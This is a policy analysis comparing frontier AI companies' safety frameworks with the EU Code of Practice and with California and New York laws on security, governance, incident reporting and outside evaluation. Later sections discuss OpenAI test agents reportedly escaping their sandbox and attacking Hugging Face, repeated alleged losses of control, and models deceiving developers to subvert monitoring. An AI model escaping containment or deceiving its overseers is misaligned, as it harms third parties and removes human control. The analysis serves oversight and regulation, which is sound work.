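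Google also applies its decision more narrowly than the Code, whose acceptance rule covers further development, internal use and external release. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires adequate deployment safeguards only before external release. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them before high-risk internal uses, but not for further development. Google says that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now, and it could argue that these staff controls make internal misuse unlikely. That would be a reason to find the internal risk acceptable, but it doesn't justify leaving internal use out of the decision.

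### Whether rivals' weaker safeguards can justify a release

Google lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors that may influence whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google writes, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It gives a more detailed example in which a competitor's model has reached the same capability level with less effective safeguards than Google's. Similarly, Google may accept security that matches or exceeds what other companies give comparable models.

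Google judges whether a model reaches a misuse level by how much it would help attackers compared with a world without generative AI, so similar models from competitors do not affect the result. Google considers those models only afterwards, when it decides how much protection is enough.

No provision of the EU's Code addresses this reasoning directly. Signatories may study the capabilities of competing models as part of their risk analysis, and they may consider the number and motivation of likely attackers. The Code also makes one comparison like Google's, exempting a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption would not apply just because a competitor has poor safeguards on a model that it runs on its own servers.

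Elsewhere the Code is stricter about comparisons between models. A signatory can reduce some of its duties by showing that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if it knows the reference model well enough to assess it fully and has no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. A new reference model must also have passed the full assessment. A competitor's badly protected model would normally fail these conditions. The Code's rule for accepting risk concerns the risks "stemming from the model", not how much the model adds to an existing danger.

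The most plausible reading of the Code is that Google may consider competitors' safeguards when estimating its own model's risk. If criminals already have an equally good and less protected tool, fewer of them will use Google's, and a realistic estimate should reflect that. Google would still have to show that its own model's remaining risk was acceptable, and a release justified only by a competitor's model being less safe would be hard to reconcile with the Code.

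There is a serious case for going further. Safeguards also block legitimate users, such as biologists and security researchers, and add little safety if attackers can switch to another model. If Google holds back, it may also lose customers to a less careful company and leave the world no safer. Google makes the related point that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

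The argument against this reasoning is that small risks add up when every company uses it. Suppose one company's model creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year, and five other companies each add 0.2 percentage points. Each of the five can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they double the risk. Each new release also becomes part of the baseline for the next company, so weak safeguards at one company can lower the standard at all of them. The comparison can also become outdated. If Google releases a model on the assumption that attackers will use a competitor's instead, and the competitor repairs its safeguards a month later, attackers may move to Google's model. Google says its assessments "may" be updated after release, but it does not commit to reviewing a decision when the competitor it relied on improves its safeguards.

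OpenAI dealt with the same problem more carefully in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which let it lower its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI left this exception out of the compliance framework.

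Google's example assumes that its safeguards are better than the competitor's, but Google does not make this a condition, and it does not promise to disclose when the comparison influenced a release. Requiring both would partly answer the objection, because a company could no longer lower its standard all the way to a competitor's, or lower it unnoticed. Small risks could still add up across companies. To prevent that, each company would have to judge its model's risk without subtracting the risk its competitors have already created, as the Code's wording appears to require.

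## Security, review and responsibility

A decision that a risk is acceptable is sound only while the safeguards work, nobody steals the model, and the company notices when circumstances change. The Code therefore has rules on security, reviewing the framework and the Model Reports, and who in the company is responsible for what. Some company texts match the Code almost word for word in these areas.

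### Where the wording matches

Google published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, and version 3.1 in April 2026. Comparing both versions with the Code shows roughly when each shared phrase entered Google's framework.

| The Code | Google, version 3.0 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" | Same words | Same words |
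| Safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | Same words | Same words |
| "Justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | Same words without "systemic" | Same words without "systemic" |
| The framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined" | "Has been materially undermined" | "Has been materially undermined" |
| No need to duplicate earlier assessments that are "still appropriate" | No need to repeat steps where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate" | Removed |
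| "Systemic risk" | Used once | Removed |
| "Non-state external threats, insider threats" | Not mentioned | "Insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors" |
| Clear responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation" | No section on governance | Nearly the same words |

Most of the matches were already in version 3.0, including the "materially undermined" clause. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced that version as a refinement of Google's risk assessment process. Version 3.0 came out a week before California's governor signed SB 53, so the Code is more likely than SB 53 to be the source of the matches. Google also changed the framework's opening line, which referred to the "powerful capabilities of foundation models" in February 2025 and the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models" by September. The term "high-impact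 capabilities" comes from the AI Act, so Google could have taken it directly from the Act rather than from the Code.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework moved closer to the Code in some places and further away in others. Google replaced its one mention of "systemic risk" with "significant and severe risk". The change makes it more likely that Google is avoiding the legal term on purpose, but the new wording also matches the framework's two kinds of capability level, the lower of which Google added in the same version.

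OpenAI's compliance framework has no earlier version, but one of its headings combines wording from the Code and California law. The Code's security appendix has a part called "Protection of unreleased model parameters". OpenAI uses the same title but replaces "parameters" with "weights", which is California's term. Its next heading keeps the Code's "parameters".

Long identical phrases are strong evidence that two texts share a source, but they don't show who copied whom. Google and OpenAI took part in drafting the Code, so some of the wording may have started with them. A company could also have taken the Code's language indirectly, from the example framework by METR (2025), since an older version of that framework used the Code's third draft. Short phrases are weaker evidence because they may already be in common use. For example, California's SB 53 referred to "safety and security protocols"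 before lawmakers renamed them, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, so "safety and security" was in use in the US as well as Europe.

Matching wording can show at most that someone wrote the framework with the Code, or a related text, at hand, not that the company changed its practice.

### OpenAI's security measures

The Code's security appendix has five parts. The first covers ordinary office security, such as strong passwords, email filtering and software updates. The other four correspond to the four rows of OpenAI's table, in the same order.

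| Row in OpenAI's table | Measures that OpenAI shares with the Code | Measures in the Code that OpenAI does not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of unreleased model weights | Encryption in storage and transit; access controls; physical security with inspections | A register of every copy; decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing, which protects the weights while a chip is using them |
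| Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters | Access for authorised staff only, with regular review; rate limits | A minimum of one access review every six months; security review of the software interfaces |
| Insider threats | Staff screening; training; sandboxes, which isolate a running model | Checks of training data for tampering |
| Security assurance | Red-teaming; outside assessments; ways for outsiders to report flaws; a team that responds to incidents | Periodic integrity tests of staff |

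OpenAI calls its list "non-exhaustive", so it may take some of the missing measures without mentioning them. The Code also lets a signatory replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, provided it justifies the replacement in the Model Report. OpenAI goes further than the Code in one respect, because its examples of controls on access to weights include approval by more than one person.

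Still, OpenAI adopted the Code's headings more faithfully than its requirements. The Code specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security and a check of access rights at least every six months. OpenAI promises "encryption" and "regular review", and an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken either promise.

OpenAI also leaves out the "Security Goal", on which the rest of the Code's security rules depend. In this goal, a signatory must specify which attackers its measures should stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. OpenAI says its measures meet "the goals described above", but those goals are general, such as keeping its critical assets confidential and available. It does not say which attackers it is trying to stop, so readers cannot judge whether the measures are strong enough.

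Some of the practices predate the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already required independent security audits for models with High capability. OpenAI's new table lists such audits under a European heading.

OpenAI's sandbox promise shows that a company's statement may match the Code but reveal little about the company's practice. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that the models can send little data out. Less than two months later, OpenAI's test agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The Code calls for sandboxes mainly to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, so the attack does not prove that OpenAI breached this measure. But anyone who relied on OpenAI's statement would have overestimated how well the company could contain its models.

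### Google's Security Level 2+

Google defines its security levels using a scale from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND ranks security by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Google has added a level between the second and third.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, until April 2026 |
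| 2+ (Google's own) | The same, plus insiders and well-resourced groups outside government | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, since April 2026 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Models that substantially speed up AI progress |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Models that can replace a team of AI researchers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nowhere |

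The attackers Google added in April are the ones the Code's Security Goal must cover. Google's description is more demanding than the Code's "non-state external threats" because it includes "well-resourced". Several of Google's example measures also resemble those in the Code's appendix, including background checks on staff with sensitive access, sandboxes, red-teaming, and a review of training data for "signs of tampering" (the Code has "indications of tampering"). Its examples of dedicated teams for insider risk and a proactive search for intruders go beyond the Code's list.

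It is less clear that Level 2+ protects against the attackers it is meant to stop. Those attackers are much the same as at RAND's third level, but Google ranks 2+ below that level. One measure Google reserves for Level 3 is preventing "unilateral access", so that no employee can reach the weights alone. This is among the most direct defences against a dishonest insider, and OpenAI includes something similar in its table. A METR template framework that uses the Code's terms calls for at least RAND's third level. Campos likewise equated the Code's goal with Level 3.

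Google raised its security level for weapons from Level 2 to Level 2+ without revising its reasons. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, it justified Level 2 by arguing that the people a model would help most are unlikely to pose a threat like that of RAND's "OC3" groups, the category for criminal syndicates and insiders. In version 3.1, it used the same argument for Level 2+, even though that level is meant to stop attackers of that kind.

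Google writes that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but decides that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. The Code requires a signatory's security goal to include the attackers it expects. Google could reply that it doesn't expect an attack just because state actors might be interested, and that automated defences would limit the damage from a theft. A regulator could reasonably answer that Google has identified state actors as likely thieves but left them out of its security goal.

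Google "recommends" Level 2+ for the whole industry, lists measures that it "may include", and can accept less if competitors protect similar models no better. The post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the level and describes Google as committing to a higher standard, but "committing" is too strong. Google also adopts RAND's goals but not the concrete measures RAND suggests for reaching them. The Code does nearly the opposite, giving the company some freedom in setting its goal and then prescribing measures in detail.

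### Yearly reviews and changelogs

A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counted from when it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined the framework, or will. The assessment has two parts:

- Adequacy: whether the framework suits the company's models, including how the company expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months.
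- Adherence: whether the company has followed its framework, with every lapse, the reasons for it, and a plan to prevent more where there is a risk of that.

The Code's examples of grounds for an early assessment include a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risks of a company's own model, or of a similar model from another developer, are not acceptable. The attack on Hugging Face could therefore have been a reason for Anthropic and Google, as well as OpenAI, to reassess their frameworks.

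Google promises both parts of the assessment but not the plan to correct lapses. Its trigger is also narrower than the Code's, because it covers only what "has been" undermined. If Google learned that a model due in two months would defeat its current safeguards, the Code would require an assessment immediately, whereas Google's text would let the company wait until the problem had occurred.

Google promised in version 3.0 to update its framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only to review it. The Code also requires a yearly assessment, with an update where appropriate, so the new wording is closer to the Code but commits Google to less. Version 3.1 has Google's first real changelog, whereas version 3.0 only listed the dates of earlier versions. The Code requires a reason for every change, but only one of the log's six entries, the one on security, gives a reason.

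OpenAI will complete an assessment at least every 12 months "from the Effective Dates" of SB 53 and the Code. The first deadline under SB 53 is therefore 1 January 2027. OpenAI does not define the Code's effective date. If it means August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began, the first assessment was due by August 2026. The Code does not require companies to publish these assessments, so the public may not learn whether OpenAI met that deadline.

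OpenAI also makes its legal department responsible for considering other factors, such as new laws, more capable models and incidents elsewhere in the industry, but does not clearly promise an early assessment when one arises. The company will write a plan to correct lapses, but only "for the EU Code of Practice", even though California is where a developer faces penalties for breaking its own framework.

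OpenAI will record material updates to its framework and their justifications in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. The changelog comes from the Code, while the 30-day deadline and the limit to material changes come from California's SB 53. The commitment meets SB 53's requirements more fully than the Code's, because the Code requires an entry for every update, with a version number and a date, and gives signatories five business days to send the new text to the AI Office. OpenAI may follow those stricter rules for the fuller framework it files with the AI Office.

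### Updates to Model Reports

The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. This six-month rule comes only from the Code, since SB 53 requires a public report with each new model. OpenAI says it will "determine whether to update" the report every six months, a promise it could keep without updating the report.

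In fairness, the Code also allows a signatory to skip an update in three cases, and OpenAI lists the same three:

- The model has not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that the company has already assessed, for which OpenAI cites the Code's appendix by number.

The first exception is wider in OpenAI's version. The Code requires that the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what its setting allows it to do all be unchanged, whereas OpenAI requires only that the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. If OpenAI connected an existing model to its users' email and bank accounts without retraining it, the Code's exception would not apply, because the new setting would allow the model to do more. OpenAI's exception might apply, although the company has a separate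 rule for new uses that materially increase risk.

The Code also requires a company that deliberately changes a model to finish the assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. OpenAI promises to update the report "as appropriate" after an assessment, but doesn't say whether it will do so before releasing the changed model.

Google does not mention Model Reports in its framework, but it reassesses a new version of a model if added capabilities could "materially undermine" its reasons for accepting the risk. This is close to the Code's test for updating a report. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a similar schedule, but they cover the company's models together and do not replace the Code's Model Reports.

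### Who is responsible

The eighth commitment in the EU's Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company may organise them in its own way, but the Code presumes that it complies if it assigns them as follows:

- Oversight: a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
- Ownership: the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
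- Support and monitoring: at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps them, checks their work and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also run research or products.
- Assurance: someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the system works, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The separation matters most when a release is late, because the head of product then has strong reasons to decide that a risk is acceptable. The Code therefore adds a second executive and an auditor who reports directly to the board.

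OpenAI divides responsibility by legal entity. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the official provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board exercises "systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, which is the clearest match with any of the Code's four roles. Material changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

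This gives European regulators an identifiable company and board to deal with, but the Irish board may not be able to stop a dangerous model. It could presumably refuse to offer one in the EU. However, the decision the Code requires also covers development and internal use, and OpenAI does not say that a subsidiary's directors can halt either. The Safety and Security Committee has broader formal powers. According to the 2025 Preparedness Framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action".

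OpenAI is vaguer about the other roles. It does not say which executives own the risks. Its Safety Advisory Group does part of the support and monitoring role by making recommendations. OpenAI also promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", but it describes no internal auditor who reports to a board on risk management. It mentions the chief compliance officer only as one of those who may propose changes to the framework.

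Anthropic had filled more of the roles before the Code was final. Version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, from May 2025, put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of designing and carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive decided whether to proceed with a model, then sent their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could report breaches anonymously to the officer or the board. This arrangement resembles the Code's, except that the officer helped make the decisions as well as monitor them, and security auditors reported to management, whereas under the Code assurance goes to the board. When it announced its compliance framework, Anthropic asked for a law against punishing employees who raise concerns about violations. The Code mentions this protection only as a sign of a healthy culture.

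Google's one-paragraph governance section describes the company's structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but does not name a body or an office. In a separate update on responsible AI, Google (2026) writes that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council might fill the oversight role, although the managers on it may be supervising their own work.

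Google evidently has a body that approves releases and is willing to name it in public. But the framework doesn't name this body, so Google could abolish it or take away its power without editing the framework or adding an entry to the changelog.

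## Serious incidents and the deadlines for reporting them

All three laws can require a developer to report a safeguard failure to a public authority, but they differ on which failures must be reported. The main test under EU law is whether a model has contributed to serious harm, and a single death is enough. In California and New York, the test is whether harm resulted from one of a short list of extreme causes, with an exception for models that deceive their developers. A company may therefore have to report an incident to the AI Office within days but not to California, or the reverse.

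### What counts as an incident

Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The Code describes a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have occurred but did not. Signatories must take near misses into account but need not report each one.

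The Code sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which is not in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Examples are a cyberattack, the theft of model weights, and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The Code does not explicitly require the breach to cause one of the Act's four harms. However, its glossary gives the Act's definition priority over any competing one, so a company could argue that a breach without such harm is not a serious incident. This argument is weak for a signatory, because the Code is also meant to be read in a way that serves its purpose of limiting systemic risk, and a deadline for breaches would have little point if most breaches did not count as serious incidents.

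California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

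SB 53's rule on deception applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), this is the only trigger in either SB 53 or the AI Act that does not require confirmed harm.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same term and definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The original version, since replaced, referred to "safety incidents" and tied them to a separate threshold of critical harm, which was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

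Europe and California define reportable incidents very differently. If a chatbot's medical advice led to one user's death, the developer would have a serious incident to report in Europe. In California it would probably have nothing to report, because nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. California could require a report if a model doing ordinary work inside the company falsified its activity logs to hide its actions from the staff monitoring it, even if nobody was harmed, provided the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In Europe the same event would usually be a near miss.

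Definitions based on harm can also delay reports until a warning is much less useful. A developer may discover that a model has given someone useful help with a biological weapon, but it cannot see what that person does next. In most such cases, the duty to report begins only when people fall ill. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* proposes escalating a case before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. Authorities would receive more false alarms, but requiring that severe harm be likely should limit the number.

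### Deadlines and recipients

| Law | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| The Code | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
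| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

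Illinois will also require a report within 72 hours from January 2027, as METR notes in its comparison of the laws.

Three of the Code's four deadlines come from Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems and sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days. The fourth, a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, has no counterpart in Article 73. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, lets some providers send Article 73 reports directly to the AI Office instead of going through national authorities. It did not change the deadlines, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

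The Code counts its deadlines from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The deadlines also apply if the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. Under both rules, a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report, because it learns of incidents later. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for users and for companies that build on their models to report problems.

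The first report under the Code can be incomplete, and the company notes in it whatever it does not know yet. The report covers when the incident happened, who was harmed and how, which model was involved, what chain of events led to the harm, and how the company is responding. The company updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a cautious company less reason to delay reporting.

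California's duty to report applies to more developers than its duty to publish a framework. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 53*, any frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue. But the penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. *SB 53* also requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, so the state does not depend entirely on the companies' reports.

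### How the three companies handle incidents

OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. Its compliance framework refers to an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan with a broad scope and definitions "optimized for operational decision-making". Staff first decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate and contain it, and OpenAI checks whether any law requires a report. A separate plan for cybersecurity incidents may also cover some reportable events.

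Using one broad internal definition of an incident is sensible because an engineer who notices strange behaviour should not have to know whether it meets the AI Act's definition or California's. A broad definition also covers near misses, which the company needs to know about for its risk assessments even when it does not have to report them.

OpenAI's compliance framework does not explain how the company will report the most urgent incidents on time. OpenAI writes that it will gather information "from the investigation and remediation phase" for its reports and send them "within the required deadlines", but it does not list those deadlines or promise to send a first report before the investigation is over. Finding the root cause of a complicated incident can take weeks, while the Code allows two to five days for the most urgent events. The internal plan may deal with this. The framework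 also does not mention follow-up reports or what OpenAI counts as a near miss.

OpenAI uses different terms for incidents depending on which law a passage addresses. The section on incidents is titled "Critical safety incident identification and response", which closely follows the wording of SB 53's list of required subjects. The section on Model Reports instead gives a "serious incident" as an example of an event that could require an update, and the duty to update these reports comes only from the Code. The passage on risk analysis uses both terms.

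OpenAI had procedures of this kind before it wrote the compliance framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had formal response plans, including protocols specific to AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. The framework therefore turned an existing practice into a written commitment under SB 53 and added the legal check at the end.

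The same comparison found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google. Version 3.1 of Google's safety framework has since added little. Google uses the Code's term "post-market monitoring" for watching how a model behaves and how people use it after release. It says it strives to learn from this monitoring, including as part of the "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents". Google does not define an incident, say who would receive a report, or give a deadline.

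Google says it "aims" to share information with governments in one situation, when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This aim concerns what a model could do, whereas the laws on incidents mostly concern what has already happened. A Google model below every Critical Capability Level could still contribute to a death, and Google would then have to send the AI Office a report that its framework does not mention.

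Anthropic's public descriptions of its compliance framework, from December 2025 and July 2026, mention incident response but don't define an incident, give a reporting deadline or identify who would receive reports. The July web page gives more detail on how Anthropic learns of problems. Employees can report potentially harmful uses of the company's services through an emergency alert system. Outsiders can report security flaws through a form and safety problems by email. These channels partly match the Code's requirement to make reporting easier for third parties, although the Code also calls for information about how to contact the authorities where appropriate.

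In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) uses the term "Critical Safety Incident" and recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have thus taken their main term for incidents from California law.

### The attack on Hugging Face under each law

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The main dates are these:

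- 9 to 13 July 2026: Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents from these days. They were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role, a date that Monroy (2026), in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, also gives.
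- 26 August: OpenAI published a longer account, on the same day as independent reports on the incident.

Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested links to tests of hacking ability. It found no effect on other models, datasets or software packages that its customers use, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No deaths or injuries were reported.

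| Law | Was the incident reportable? | Deadline, counted from 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach, though the Act's own definition leaves some doubt | 25 July |
| SB 53 | Doubtful; only the rule on deception could apply | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in effect | 23 July, if it had applied and the test was met |

The case is clearest under the Code, which lists a cyberattack as an example of a serious breach. OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The deadline could have fallen before 25 July if OpenAI had reason to suspect its own models earlier, and California's attorney general alleges that it had earlier warning signs.

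OpenAI could object that the attack caused none of the four harms listed in the AI Act. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, which might count as serious harm to property, but there are too few public facts to tell.

OpenAI could also object that an unreleased research model played the main part in the attack, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. This objection is less convincing because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests for the test, but the Code's concept of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. The duty to report also covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release.

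On balance, OpenAI should have reported the attack to the AI Office if it was following the Code. The AI Office could not yet have fined OpenAI for not reporting it, because the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. If OpenAI sent its first report on 25 July and had not resolved the incident, an update was due by 22 August, when those powers were in force.

Three of the four events SB 53 covers are easy to rule out, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and, as far as the public record shows, the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. The fourth requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls. Breaking out of a test environment subverts those controls, but an agent can do that without deceiving anyone.

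If the agents did deceive OpenAI, the exception for tests would probably not help the company, because the exercise was designed to measure hacking ability and did not include tricking OpenAI's own staff or monitoring systems. It would still be necessary to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI later described the incident as a "warning shot", which supports the view that it did. In July, however, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control", because the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them with tools it had supplied. Her objection matters less in Europe, where the test for a breach does not depend on why the model acted as it did.

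New York's law uses the same definition of an incident as California's. If this incident met that definition, OpenAI would have had three days to report it under New York's law, instead of the fifteen California allows.

### What OpenAI is known to have reported

A day after OpenAI identified its agents, it told the public what they had done. A public statement does not replace a report to the AI Office, which must cover specified points and which the company must keep updating. The Code does not require anyone to publish these reports, and EU confidentiality rules apply to them. The lack of a public copy is therefore not evidence that OpenAI failed to send a report.

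No news report has surfaced of a filing with California's Office of Emergency Services. This is weak evidence that no one filed, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. OpenAI may also have concluded that it had no duty to file. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the outcome a mistake.

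California learned more through an investigation that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in September. According to the complaint he filed on 16 November, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Bonta also says that the company did not provide detailed information about dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK cautions that the figure of more than 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

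Even if the numbers are right, OpenAI did not necessarily break a reporting rule each time. An agent that briefly reaches the internet during a test and does no harm has probably not caused a serious incident. It has probably not caused a critical safety incident either, unless it used deception. For example, the complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent left its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff stepped in. Under the Code this looks like a near miss, unless the contact caused harm that has not become public.

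Under the Code, a signatory reporting a serious incident must include any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. If some of the earlier escapes resembled the attack on Hugging Face, a complete report to the AI Office would have had to mention them. OpenAI must send California regular summaries of the risks of internal use, but these need not list individual escapes.

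The complaint also lists alleged incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, at the software code distributor RubyGems, and on Australian government websites. AI laws outside Europe and the United States often would not require companies to report such incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined rules on four areas of AI governance and found that incident reporting was the one most often missing. Of its 105 records on incident reporting, 78 confirmed that no provision existed. Only two of Australia's 45 provisions across the four areas concerned serious incidents. Other laws, such as those on privacy or computer security, may still require a company to notify the government or the people affected.

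After the attack, OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported on 22 August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. For incidents, the most useful amendment would require developers to report serious escapes from a test environment, whether or not the model deceived anyone or caused an injury. California would then learn of an attack like the one on Hugging Face from the developer, without having to open an investigation first.

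## Assessment by outside experts

Regulators usually learn of an incident from the company responsible, and beforehand they depend largely on the company's own tests. Outside experts can reduce that dependence. Evaluators test the model, reviewers read the company's case for releasing it, and auditors check whether the company followed its own procedures. The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use third parties, and the public promises of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closer to those state rules than to the Code.

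### The Code's rule

The EU's Code requires companies to have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to testing by their own staff. The external tests are part of the full risk assessment, so they take place before the model goes on the market. The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately. A company that brings in specialists on biological weapons still needs qualified outside evaluators to test for cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

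An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. It also needs significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate security, and it must agree to protect any trade secrets it needs to see. The Code does not say how large a fee creates financial dependence. A university group that charges for one study would probably qualify, but a small firm whose only client is an AI company probably would not.

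The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that the company has already assessed. It applies if:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to affect the risk;
- the company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

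A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could meet these conditions. A new flagship usually could not, because companies release flagships to improve on earlier scores. But the comparison covers one risk at a time, so a flagship that improved at hacking but not at persuasion might need outside tests for cyber offence but not for manipulation. The reference model can also be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, even if no outsider ever tested it.

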